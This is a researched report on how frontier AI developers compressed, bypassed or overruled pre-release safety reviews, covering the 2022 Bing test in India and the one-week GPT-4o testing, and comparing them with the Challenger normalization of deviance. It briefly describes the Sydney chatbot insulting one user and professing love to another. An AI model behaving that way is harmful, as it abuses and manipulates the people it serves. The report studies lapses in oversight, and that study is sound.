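# Compressed and bypassed safety reviews at frontier AI developers, and how staff reacted

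## What a safety review is, and what it would mean for skipping one to become normal

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their own rules usually call for a safety review before they release a new model, consisting of tests, expert judgement and a sign-off. Reviewers check whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, or could do serious damage without anyone asking it to. When the companies began writing these rules, no law required them to.

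Employees, journalists and in some cases the companies have described episodes, the earliest from 2022, in which a developer skipped the safety review, rushed it, set aside its conclusion or published the results late. Staff may have continued to see each episode as a failure, or they may have got used to them. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called the second process "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In this process, a group departs from its own standard, nothing bad follows, and after enough repetitions the group accepts the departure as normal.

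### From a trained model to a release

Procedures differ between companies, but OpenAI has published enough of its own to serve as an example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy that dates from December 2023. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI uses other checks for lesser harms.

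The review starts with capability tests. Staff run the model through automated sets of questions and tasks, and they decide in advance what score would suggest a dangerous level of ability. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the idea to the release of the agent, and include practical problems such as troubleshooting a laboratory process. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, at its most powerful settings, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a finished model.

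In red teaming, which takes more labour, people deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously so that the company finds the faults before its users do. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that one pass is not enough because the model's answers vary, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on another attempt. Its testers therefore run several rounds, both on the model itself and on the product built around it. OpenAI classes expert red teaming, laboratory studies and outside evaluations as "deep dives". Every model the policy covers must take the automated tests, and deep dives follow when reviewers want more evidence.

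None of these testers has the power to stop a release. They can report what they find, but to do so they need time with something close to the version that users will get. The developer may finish that version only shortly before launch. If training overruns and the launch date doesn't change, the testers have less time.

Staff then compile the results into a Capabilities Report and compare them with two thresholds. A model reaches High if, for instance, it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. (The 2023 version had four grades, and OpenAI (2024) promised not to release a model that scored above "Medium" until safeguards had brought the score back down.) If a model reaches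 either threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could come about, what blocks each of them, how well the blocks work and how much risk remains. Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold depends partly on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment". When a launch is a week away, a High rating can mean more work and a missed date, so borderline scores are likely to cause argument.

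Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak, but it cannot block a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes "all final decisions", including the decision to accept any remaining risk, and may do so without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". The Board of Directors may reverse a decision.

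The Board can only use that power in time if it hears of a problem before launch. Under the 2023 version, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group was to send its reports to leadership and the Board at the same time. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises a Board committee "visibility into processes" and the right to ask for reports. An employee who thinks the company is breaking the policy can raise a concern through an internal channel and request a summary of the test results.

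On paper, Microsoft had more layers of review. OpenAI's new models went to a Deployment Safety Board that the two companies shared, and Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately.

In the last step, the developer publishes a model card, or system card, that describes the tests it ran, the results and the known risks. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for deciding to release the model. This step is the easiest to put off because customers can use a model before its card exists. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI set no deadline for publication and no minimum number of days for testing.

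OpenAI has since changed the sequence. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review when a model moves from research to internal use and another when it moves from internal use to the public. It also conceded that the new requirements slow OpenAI's releases.

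### Four different failures

News reports often don't distinguish between four things that can go wrong with a safety review. Suppose a company has set a launch date of 1 June.

- A bypassed review is a release or live test that goes ahead without a sign-off the rules require. A product team switches the model on for users in one country while the safety committee is still waiting for the test results.
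- In a compressed review, the company does carry out the checks, but in much less time than staff think they need or than earlier models got. Testers who had ten weeks with the last model get six days with this one.
- An overruled review ends with reviewers advising against release and someone senior setting them aside. The committee asks for another month, and the chief executive launches on 1 June anyway.
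- Late disclosure means that the company publishes its safety results after the model is already in use. The committee approves the model in May, and the model card comes out in July.

Only bypassing a review breaks the company's procedure by definition. OpenAI's framework allows the chief executive to overrule the advisory group. If a company never set a length for its reviews, a compressed review breaks no written rule, and the case against it rests on the testers' opinion or a comparison with earlier models. Late disclosure may leave users no less safe, but until the card appears, outsiders have little way to tell whether the company tested the model. A single release can combine several of these failures.

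### What the companies had promised

In addition to their own policies, the developers made two sets of public promises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first at the White House in July 2023, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy group EPIC. They promised to have people inside and outside the company red-team every major new model within the agreed scope, and to publish a report for every significant release within that scope, with the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.

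In the July text, which OpenAI reprinted in *Moving AI governance forward*, the promises about particular models apply only to those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier. If "current" refers to the day of release, a company that releases the second-best model in the world does not have to publish a report on it. A September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the company's own best. Neither text sets a deadline for reports.

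The second set came at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. They agreed to go ahead with a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy it at all. Neither set makes a promise about time, though the companies' promise in Seoul to give the work "sufficient resources" comes closest.

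Both sets of commitments were voluntary. They included no penalty and gave no outside body the power to hold back a release. The Seoul signatories set their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". They could also change their approach, even by loosening their rules, without breaking their commitments, as long as they announced the change and gave reasons.

### The O-rings

Vaughan spent years studying the records of the Challenger launch and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints. Concerns about the rings went back to the late 1970s. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recounts that when engineers found damage, they worked out the cause and fixed it, for example by adding a heat-resistant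 putty as an extra sealant. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, the repairs seemed to work, and NASA came to see the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk.

Vaughan repeatedly found the same sequence in the documents. A sign of danger appeared, NASA officially acknowledged it, its engineers reviewed the evidence, an official decision accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each time, the engineers compared the new evidence with what they had accepted the time before, rather than with the standard they had started with in 1977. Each step was small, and the organisation did not notice the change. By 1986, the engineers accepted damage to the seals as an expected result of flying, which they would have refused to do earlier.

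The wording of one limit also weakened. In Psych Safety's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, a rule, "a no-go below 53°F" (about 12°C), becomes an observation that nobody has to act on, that lower temperatures "are in the direction of badness". Engineers did warn about the cold before the last flight, but they lacked the data to convince NASA's managers.

Vaughan found that no one broke a rule or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk, according to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book. The official inquiry and the press had settled on a simpler explanation, that managers under schedule and budget pressure knowingly overrode the engineers. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'," Vaughan writes in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*; engineers and managers had both looked at the damage and at the safe flights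 that followed, and believed the shuttle was fit to fly. Astronomy magazine describes an agency that had followed every prescribed procedure, which is why people inside it did not think they had done anything wrong. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that conduct outsiders regard as plainly deviant can become "normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation".

Schedule pressure also plays a part in Vaughan's account, but not the one the press gave it. She told the same interviewer that outside pressures trickle down through an organisation "in very subtle and insidious ways". On this view, the schedule gradually shaped what people thought a reasonable engineer would accept over the years, so nobody had to choose it over safety on the final night. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short summary for people who work on patient safety, lists two other causes alongside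 schedule pressure: knowledge was split between separate parts of NASA, and staff minimized or explained away unwelcome test results. In a later chapter for NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan drew a parallel with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 and warned that the agency was still under schedule pressure.

People now use "normalization of deviance" loosely, for any shortcut that has become a habit. Vaughan's case is narrower, since NASA kept following its procedure while the standard it applied loosened. Of the four failures above, the compressed review comes closest to that pattern, because the committee still meets and signs the form but has less testing to rely on. A bypassed review fits less well, because someone can point to the missing sign-off, though it could still become normal in the looser sense.

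The analogy is also weak because NASA's engineers had damaged O-rings to examine, so they could learn something about the hazard from each flight, even if they drew the wrong lesson. A developer that cuts a test short learns very little about whether its review was adequate from a month without incidents after launch, because the model may be harmless or nobody may have tried the dangerous thing yet. That month can still reassure people, as a shuttle's safe return did.

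### Five signs

Vaughan's account suggests what an outsider should look for if the same thing were happening at an AI company.

The most direct sign that skipping safety reviews had become normal would be people citing earlier exceptions as precedent. At NASA, the last accepted risk became the reference point for the next. The equivalent at a developer would be a manager who defends six days of testing because the previous model had seven and turned out fine. Six days of testing would not show this without that justification.

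If skipping safety reviews were becoming normal, we would also expect people to consider less testing time sufficient. Both the length of testing and people's view of it matter. If a company cuts testing from months to days and the testers protest that days are too few, the testers have kept their standard even though the company's practice has changed.

One sign that skipping reviews has become normal is that a lapse comes to light and the company doesn't change what caused it. Changing the cause could mean moving a launch date or giving someone the power to delay a launch, rather than apologising and then doing the same with the next model. Corrections alone don't show that the cause has been fixed. NASA made one after another, and they helped everyone feel that the problem was under control.

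Insiders stop being surprised when a review is skipped. Vaughan told Astronomy that the process at NASA went on "until accepting the failure was normal and routine for them". This is the most telling of the five signs and the hardest to observe, because employees who have stopped noticing have no reason to talk to reporters, and those who do talk are likely to be still shocked. Messages and memos from the time are better evidence than interviews given years later.

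Finally, the company rewrites the rule to fit the practice, as happened when the temperature limit became just a remark. Companies also revise safety policies for good reasons, and the Seoul signatories expected to revise theirs. To tell the cases apart, it helps to know whether the looser practice came before the looser rule, and whether the company gave a reason other than convenience. If a company makes a rule stricter after a lapse, that is evidence against normalization.

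### Three other explanations

A company could show several of these signs even if no one's standards had drifted, because a thin review has at least three other possible explanations.

One possibility is that leaders may know a review was inadequate and release the model anyway, because a competitor is about to launch or investors are waiting. Vaughan rejected this explanation for NASA's 1986 decision to launch Challenger, but it could still be true of an AI company forty years later. When standards have drifted, everyone in the record sounds sincere. A knowing override should leave different evidence, such as warnings that reached the person who decided, reasons that mention the release date but not the risk, and perhaps an effort to keep the decision quiet.

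The shorter review may also have been good enough, as OpenAI has argued. In May 2024 it said it would need to add time for safety testing before major launches. But eleven months later, in the second version of the framework, it said it could now release better models more often than ever, and so needed automated tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment", with "periodic deeper dives" to check those tests. This is reasonable, since automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and safeguards that OpenAI has already tested on one model can often be used for the next. But the argument depends on the deeper dives taking place and on the testers agreeing that they have had enough time. If they say they haven't, it is hard to tell whether the review was justifiably streamlined or simply cut short.

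The third explanation is that staff may see each missed review as a failure and say so, but be overruled because their role is only to advise. This is plausible under OpenAI's framework, in which leadership appoints the members of an advisory group and may decline its advice. To outsiders, the result looks the same as normalization, with one thin review after another, but staff keep objecting internally, and some of them resign or go to the press.

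This last explanation is compatible with either an override or a drift among the executives. Normalization need not reach everyone in a company at once, and the people who set launch dates seldom run the tests. After seeing several hurried launches pass without incident, an executive may sincerely regard a week as the usual time for a review, while a tester who knows which experiments did not fit into that week may never come to see it that way.

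## The 2022 Bing test in India and the joint safety board

The earliest reported lapse came in 2022, when Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. According to former OpenAI staff and two later investigations by journalists, that version ran on an OpenAI model that the two companies' joint safety board had not approved. Microsoft denied this in 2024, but one news report says it has since confirmed the part about the model.

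The test does not seem to have hurt anyone. It matters because at least one person at OpenAI knew by December 2022 that the approval was missing, and because some of what staff said and wrote around that time has since become public.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft relied on OpenAI for its most capable models, and the two companies ran the Deployment Safety Board together. In its 2023 submission to the British government, Microsoft said the board's processes dated from 2021 and that the companies had expected to need a thorough safety review well before any law or outside commitment required one.

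The companies agreed on a set of capability thresholds. The board had to review any model that reached one of them before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a product such as Bing. Teams from both companies prepared a file for the board on how they had identified, measured and mitigated risks. The file drew on adversarial testing and, where the teams thought it appropriate, outside evaluations. The review also included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft said the companies had put several frontier models through this process, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

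Microsoft could add filters and other protections during its own later review of the finished product, and measure whether they worked. Hard questions could go to its Responsible AI Council, which company president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott co-chaired.

Much else about the board is not public. Microsoft described the review without naming the board's members, giving thresholds, or explaining whether the board could forbid a release or only advise against it. It also did not explain how the two companies settled disagreements or what happened to a team that went ahead without approval. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a forum post by an outside observer, links to three public mentions of the board and calls the details "opaque".

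Microsoft's description also doesn't make clear whether a limited trial on live users needed the board's approval. Search companies constantly try new features on a small share of their users, and an engineer might consider such a trial part of testing rather than a release. The people at OpenAI who later complained assumed that the trial in India needed approval. They had a good argument, because a person in India who typed a question into Bing was using the model, whatever Microsoft called the trial.

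### Sydney

Microsoft spokeswoman Caitlin Roulston said the company had begun testing Bing's chatbot, codenamed Sydney, in India in late 2020 with "earlier models" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, concluded from an old complaint on a Microsoft forum that Microsoft had also tried the chatbot in Indonesia. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* also reports a test in both countries in November 2022.

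The complaint dates from 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The replies turned abusive after a user named Deepa Gupta compared Sydney to a robot called Sofia. When Gupta suggested reporting the chatbot, it replied with a string of insults, including "You are irrelevant and doomed". Semafor reported that another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service agent who answered on the forum did not recognise the product and asked whether the post was about "a Bing issue". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resembled what American users got three months later.

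Microsoft launched a preview of the new Bing on 7 February 2023, according to Udayavani's *India among top three markets for ChatGPT integrated AI-powered Bing preview* (2023). Microsoft's guide to the product (2023) lists GPT-4 among its underlying technologies, so Bing users had access to the model about a month before OpenAI released it under its own name. Microsoft told the British government that a team of experts had red-teamed the product over numerous rounds before the preview, and that other testers had looked for problems that might arise in ordinary use.

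Within about ten days, early users were reporting errors and disturbing replies. In the best-known case, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, received messages declaring love for him and insisting that he was unhappily married. Microsoft called the week a learning experience, according to ThePrint's *Microsoft defends new Bing, says AI chatbot is work in progress*. Jordi Ribas, the vice president in charge of search, wrote that very long chats could confuse the model. The company limited the length of conversations, to five turns according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India 4 months*. Microsoft still continued the expansion, and by 22 February it was bringing the chatbot to phones, according to Fortune's *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023).

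Kevin Scott told Roose that problems like his "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but Sydney had already been in use outside the lab for months, and Gupta had found much the same behaviour in November. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". According to Semafor, he later acknowledged that his team seemed to have missed some cases.

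Parakhin's remark comes closest in this episode to Vaughan's account of NASA. He took a year without known trouble as a sign that the product behaved well, although trouble had occurred and the complaint had gone to an agent who didn't know what Sydney was. NASA's engineers had at least examined the damaged seals before deciding that the damage was acceptable. Nothing suggests that Parakhin's team saw Gupta's post and made a similar decision about Sydney.

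The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the February launch with the unreleased GPT-4, because reducing the inaccurate and strange replies might take time. According to Lokmat Times's summary of the Journal's report, Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing. Business Standard reported that OpenAI had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before it started testing ChatGPT on the public. If the Journal was right, Microsoft knew of the risk and went ahead with a competitor in mind, which looks more like a deliberate override than a gradual loosening of standards. But a warning from a business partner isn't the same as a refusal by the safety board.

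### Conflicting accounts of the Indian test

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI who had resigned that April, was helping to organise an open letter about whistleblowing. He told Roose, for a New York Times article that the NZ Herald also ran, that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. He said he had heard that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the tests from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

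Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this in the same article. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. It is unclear what that predecessor was, since Microsoft had told the British government that the joint board's processes went back to 2021. The companies may have started the process before they gave the board its final form.

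Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, and that Microsoft denied it. It predicted that anyone hoping for startling allegations would be disappointed. It added that confidentiality agreements might explain why the former employees had offered so little detail.

Two later accounts support Kokotajlo on the main point. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey described the test in *The Optimist*, her 2025 book on Altman. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. Another summary, Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025), also calls the test unapproved and adds that it was the first use of GPT-4 outside OpenAI's control. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the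 New Yorker that Microsoft had released "an early version of ChatGPT" in India without completing a mandatory safety check.

Microsoft then changed its position, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an Indian news report on the New Yorker investigation. It says Microsoft confirmed after the investigation appeared that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, but it gives no exact date, quotes no statement and names no spokesperson. It also says OpenAI had advised against the Indian test, though Madhyamam may have confused this with the Journal's story about the February launch. The reporting by Hagey and the New Yorker makes a reversal plausible, but its date and wording are not established. Even in Madhyamam's account, Microsoft conceded which model it had used but did not comment on the approval.

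| Who, and when | Model used in India | Approval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Roulston, February 2023 | "Earlier models", from late 2020 | Not mentioned | Company statement |
| Kokotajlo, June 2024 | GPT-4, some OpenAI staff believed | Missing | Second-hand, from inside OpenAI |
| Microsoft's Shaw, June 2024 | No OpenAI model | Claimed only for the 2023 launch | Company statement |
| Hagey, 2025 | GPT-4 | Missing | Insiders' accounts, known here from two summaries |
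| New Yorker, April 2026 | "An early version of ChatGPT" | Required review not completed | Interviews and internal documents |
| Microsoft, as reported by Madhyamam | GPT-4 | Not mentioned | Company confirmation without its wording |

No one named in these accounts claims to have run the test or sat on the safety board. Microsoft's two spokespeople gave the company's position first-hand, but they may have relied on what colleagues told them. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he was repeating what he had heard. Gupta's complaint is first-hand, but it concerns the chatbot's behaviour, and a user could not have known which model produced the replies.

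The accounts may disagree about the model partly because they treat a long trial as a single event. If Microsoft was testing Sydney in India from late 2020, it could have changed the underlying model more than once. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, reports that the company said, less precisely, that testing began more than a year earlier. Roulston could therefore have been right about how the trial began, and Kokotajlo's colleagues about what Microsoft was running by the end of 2022. GPT-4 had finished training that August. Shaw's denial is harder to reconcile with the other accounts, because he ruled out every OpenAI model. The New Yorker's phrase, "an early version of ChatGPT", could mean GPT-4 or an older model.

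Bing may have used a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI spent about six months adjusting with human feedback before its own release. In the discussion under *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, one commenter guessed from Bing's odd, repetitive answers that Microsoft had taken the raw model and adjusted it separately. If this outsider's inference is right, OpenAI's tests of its own GPT-4 would have given only limited reassurance about Bing, and the joint review would have been even more necessary.

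Shaw and Kokotajlo also contradict each other less than they seem to about what the safety board did. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the unapproved test and let the wider launch go ahead. Shaw said a review body approved the wider launch. Both could be true. In that case, Microsoft skipped a sign-off, and reviewers found out, approved the next, larger release and, as far as has been reported, imposed no consequences. That would be a worrying sign of normalization, because it would have taught Microsoft's product teams that they could skip the board without consequences. But the board may have had no power to penalise anyone.

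### Altman's assurance about GPT-4

According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, assured the company's directors at a December 2022 meeting that a safety panel had approved several features of the forthcoming GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director and AI policy specialist, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. One would have let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, and another would have deployed it as a personal assistant.

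Hagey reports in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* that Altman told the directors the joint committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one.

As reported, Altman gave the directors a wrong assurance about a review but did not bypass the review, since GPT-4 had not yet been released. The missing approvals are mildly encouraging because they suggest the safety board did not simply pass everything it was given, although the accounts don't make clear whether it had refused the other two features or not yet decided. Altman may have knowingly misled the directors or been careless about which approvals had come through. Carelessness would fit normalization better, because someone who regards approval as a formality has little reason to keep track of it. Toner did check the approvals, which was possible only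 because a written record existed.

### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval

A similar disagreement arose in 2023, when OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo. Altman apparently told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the model did not need safety approval, and cited Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel. When Murati asked Kwon about this on Slack, he replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression."

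The New Yorker found this exchange in memos that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sent to three fellow directors in the autumn of 2023. Sutskever was building a case against Altman, so he had a reason to pick damaging material. Kwon's written reply is good evidence of what he thought, but the evidence for what Altman told Murati is weaker because it comes through Sutskever.

Kwon in effect denied having given Altman that impression, but he did not write that GPT-4 Turbo needed approval, and the exchange doesn't show whether the model later received it. Under the thresholds that Microsoft described, an updated model might not have needed a fresh review if it was no more capable than one the board had already passed. That exemption would be legitimate, but it could loosen the standard over time, because a series of small increases in capability may never trigger a full review if reviewers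 compare each version only with the one before. According to Sutskever, Altman relied on a lawyer's supposed opinion and did not point to GPT-4's record.

An OpenAI representative told the New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal". This could mean that the misunderstanding was trivial because someone corrected it at once, or that OpenAI doesn't much mind whether its chief executive knows which models need approval. The comment came more than two years after the exchange, from a company defending its leader, so it is poor evidence of how people felt in 2023. Murati, at least, thought the claim was worth checking with the lawyer Altman had named.

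### How people at OpenAI reacted

As Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur and another of OpenAI's directors, left the December 2022 meeting, an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it in the many hours of briefing she had just attended.

The employee evidently still thought that Microsoft had broken a rule that mattered. Someone who saw the safety board as a formality would hardly have called a missing approval a "breach" or gone past the chief executive to raise it with a director. Altman's reasons for keeping quiet are less clear. He may have thought the test unimportant or preferred that the directors not know, and Madhyamam even reports that nobody had told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. Only the first explanation would suggest that the lapse had come to seem normal to him.

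Jacob Hilton, who was a researcher at OpenAI at the time, told the New Yorker, "It just was kind of completely ignored." "It" could mean the safety review, in which case Hilton was describing what Microsoft did. It could also mean the incident, in which case he was describing how others reacted once they knew, and the remark would be better evidence that people had grown used to such things. Hilton himself had not grown used to them. In a June 2024 statement, reprinted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he argued that an employee who sees the company break a commitment has "no one to turn to but the company itself". The employee who approached McCauley had been in roughly that position. McCauley was a director with real authority over Altman, but she was still part of OpenAI and had no evident authority over Microsoft.

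Carroll Wainwright, another former researcher, called the lapses part of a "continual slide toward emphasizing products over safety". Of all the reactions, his comes closest to Vaughan's description of many small steps, none of them disastrous. Unlike the people taking those steps at NASA, Wainwright noticed the slide. But he and Hilton were speaking years later, after they had left OpenAI and signed the open letter, and they may have seen the pattern only in hindsight.

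Jan Leike's evidence is better because he wrote it down at the time. After the release of GPT-4, Leike, a senior safety researcher who resigned in 2024, emailed members of the board that OpenAI had been "going off the rails on its mission". He wrote that the company put product and revenue first, then making models more capable, and only then alignment and safety. His email protested these priorities and did not say that safety staff had accepted them. He was complaining about what the company rewarded, and executives could equally have stopped seeing a problem or seen it and chosen revenue.

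Leike also worried about the effect on competitors. He wrote that other companies, such as Google, were learning to "deploy faster and ignore safety problems". Vaughan studied one agency that compared each flight with its own earlier flights, whereas Leike described companies that watched each other, so one hurried launch without a disaster might lower the standard for all of them. He offered this as a warning, and the email does not show that Google had learned that lesson.

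McCauley reacted much as Leike did, writing to her fellow directors that they were "definitely at a point" where they should scrutinise the company more closely. Sue Yoon, a former board member, later said that the directors were not capable of this, and called them "a bunch of J.V. people", meaning a junior team.

These reactions come from a small and unrepresentative group, since anyone at OpenAI or Microsoft who was unconcerned had little reason to write to directors or talk to reporters. The Bing team's view would matter most, but no one from the team has explained in these accounts why it went ahead. Its members might have believed that a limited trial needed no approval, so they may not have felt that skipping the board departed from any standard.

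In November 2023, some of the directors voted to remove Altman. According to Business Today's summary of Hagey's book, the Indian test had helped strengthen their resolve. They were troubled partly by the missing approval and partly by having learned of it informally. Their public statement mentioned neither concern and said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". He returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

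## GPT-4o and the week of catastrophic-risk tests

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework a year after the Indian test. The first big launch it applied the framework to was GPT-4o, a model that accepts text, images, audio and video. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024. People with inside knowledge of the launch later told reporters that the safety team had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks because the company's leaders had already set the launch date.

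Staff ran the tests and the Safety Advisory Group looked at the results, so nobody bypassed the review this time, and the complaint is mainly about the time allowed. The evidence is better than for the Indian test because a member of the team responsible for the GPT-4o tests described how they went, and OpenAI eventually published detailed results.

### What the framework required in 2024

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI tracked four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself or improve itself without human help. Staff graded each from Low to Critical. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

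The scorecard had two grades for every category. For the pre-mitigation grade, staff tested the model without safeguards, including copies they had fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible. For the post-mitigation grade, they repeated the tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation grade was Medium or lower. For example, a model rated High if, without safeguards, it could help someone who had taken one introductory biology course make a known weapon. OpenAI then had to hold the model back until safeguards lowered the grade, and releasing it only to trusted customers could count as a safeguard. If the grade was still Critical with safeguards in place, OpenAI had to stop developing the model, except to make it safer.

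Some of this testing needs human participants. In a sample scorecard, OpenAI imagined biologists with doctorates writing instructions for developing a dangerous agent, some using only a search engine and others using a search engine and the model. If the model's help made no difference, that was evidence for a Low grade. Such an experiment takes time to organize because someone has to recruit the biologists and mark their answers.

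The advisory group then made its recommendation and the chief executive decided, as in the later version. OpenAI also promised a safety drill at least once a year and independent audits as often as the advisory group wanted them. The drills were partly meant to prepare staff for "the pressures of our business or our culture", so the company had foreseen the kind of pressure that came with GPT-4o. But it set no minimum time for the tests or for the advisory group to read the results, so a one-week review did not break the policy.

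### A launch date before the tests

The Washington Post broke the story in July 2024, and the Sun Journal reprinted it. The Post relied on three people familiar with the matter, who feared retaliation, and on a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also asked not to be named.

*Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, a Fortune article by Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), cites sources who said OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's launch for the day before Google's developer conference on 14 May. They said OpenAI knew Google would present new AI features there and wanted to draw attention away from them. OpenAI denies this and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

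By April the preparedness representative could see that the testing time would be tight. He and company leaders, including Murati, agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start "the moment we have the model". It arranged for human evaluators in different cities to stand ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the advisory group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. Before testing on the model began, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices.

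The team probably did not regard the tests as a formality, since it rehearsed them and spent so much on them. The fallback plan was also a real safeguard, because it would have let leaders keep both the launch date and the release rule after a bad result. But the plan settled only which version to launch, and the people who agreed on it seem to have taken the date as given. It would have helped only if the tests had given a clear warning in time, so it offered no protection if staff had not finished a test or could not interpret a result.

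The party invitation has become the best-known detail of the episode. One of the Post's sources complained that OpenAI had planned the celebration "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The invitation was less reckless than it sounds, because OpenAI had an earlier version in reserve and could expect to launch something on 13 May whatever the tests showed. But the testers could easily have taken it to mean that management had already made up its mind.

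### "Failed" or "squeezed"

The person who complained about the party also told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." The preparedness representative agreed that the evaluations took place in a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but he said the week was enough to complete them and did not think the team had skimped. He also said the team was rethinking its whole approach and had told itself after the launch, "Let's not do it again."

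These two insiders disagree less than the quotations suggest. The first said that the process had failed, not that the tests had missed a danger. The second defended the tests but conceded that they should not have been run this way. The headline in a repost of the article, *OpenAI Promised to Make its AI Safe* (2024), attributes "failed" to employees in general, although the article quotes only one person using the word. However, the Post also reported that employees had complained about the short testing period and that many were dismayed to see the company treat its new protocol as an afterthought.

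Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, internally and with outsiders, had held back some multimedia features to continue the safety work, and had committed to allowing more time in future. OpenAI had said much the same in public eight days after the launch, well before the Post's article appeared.

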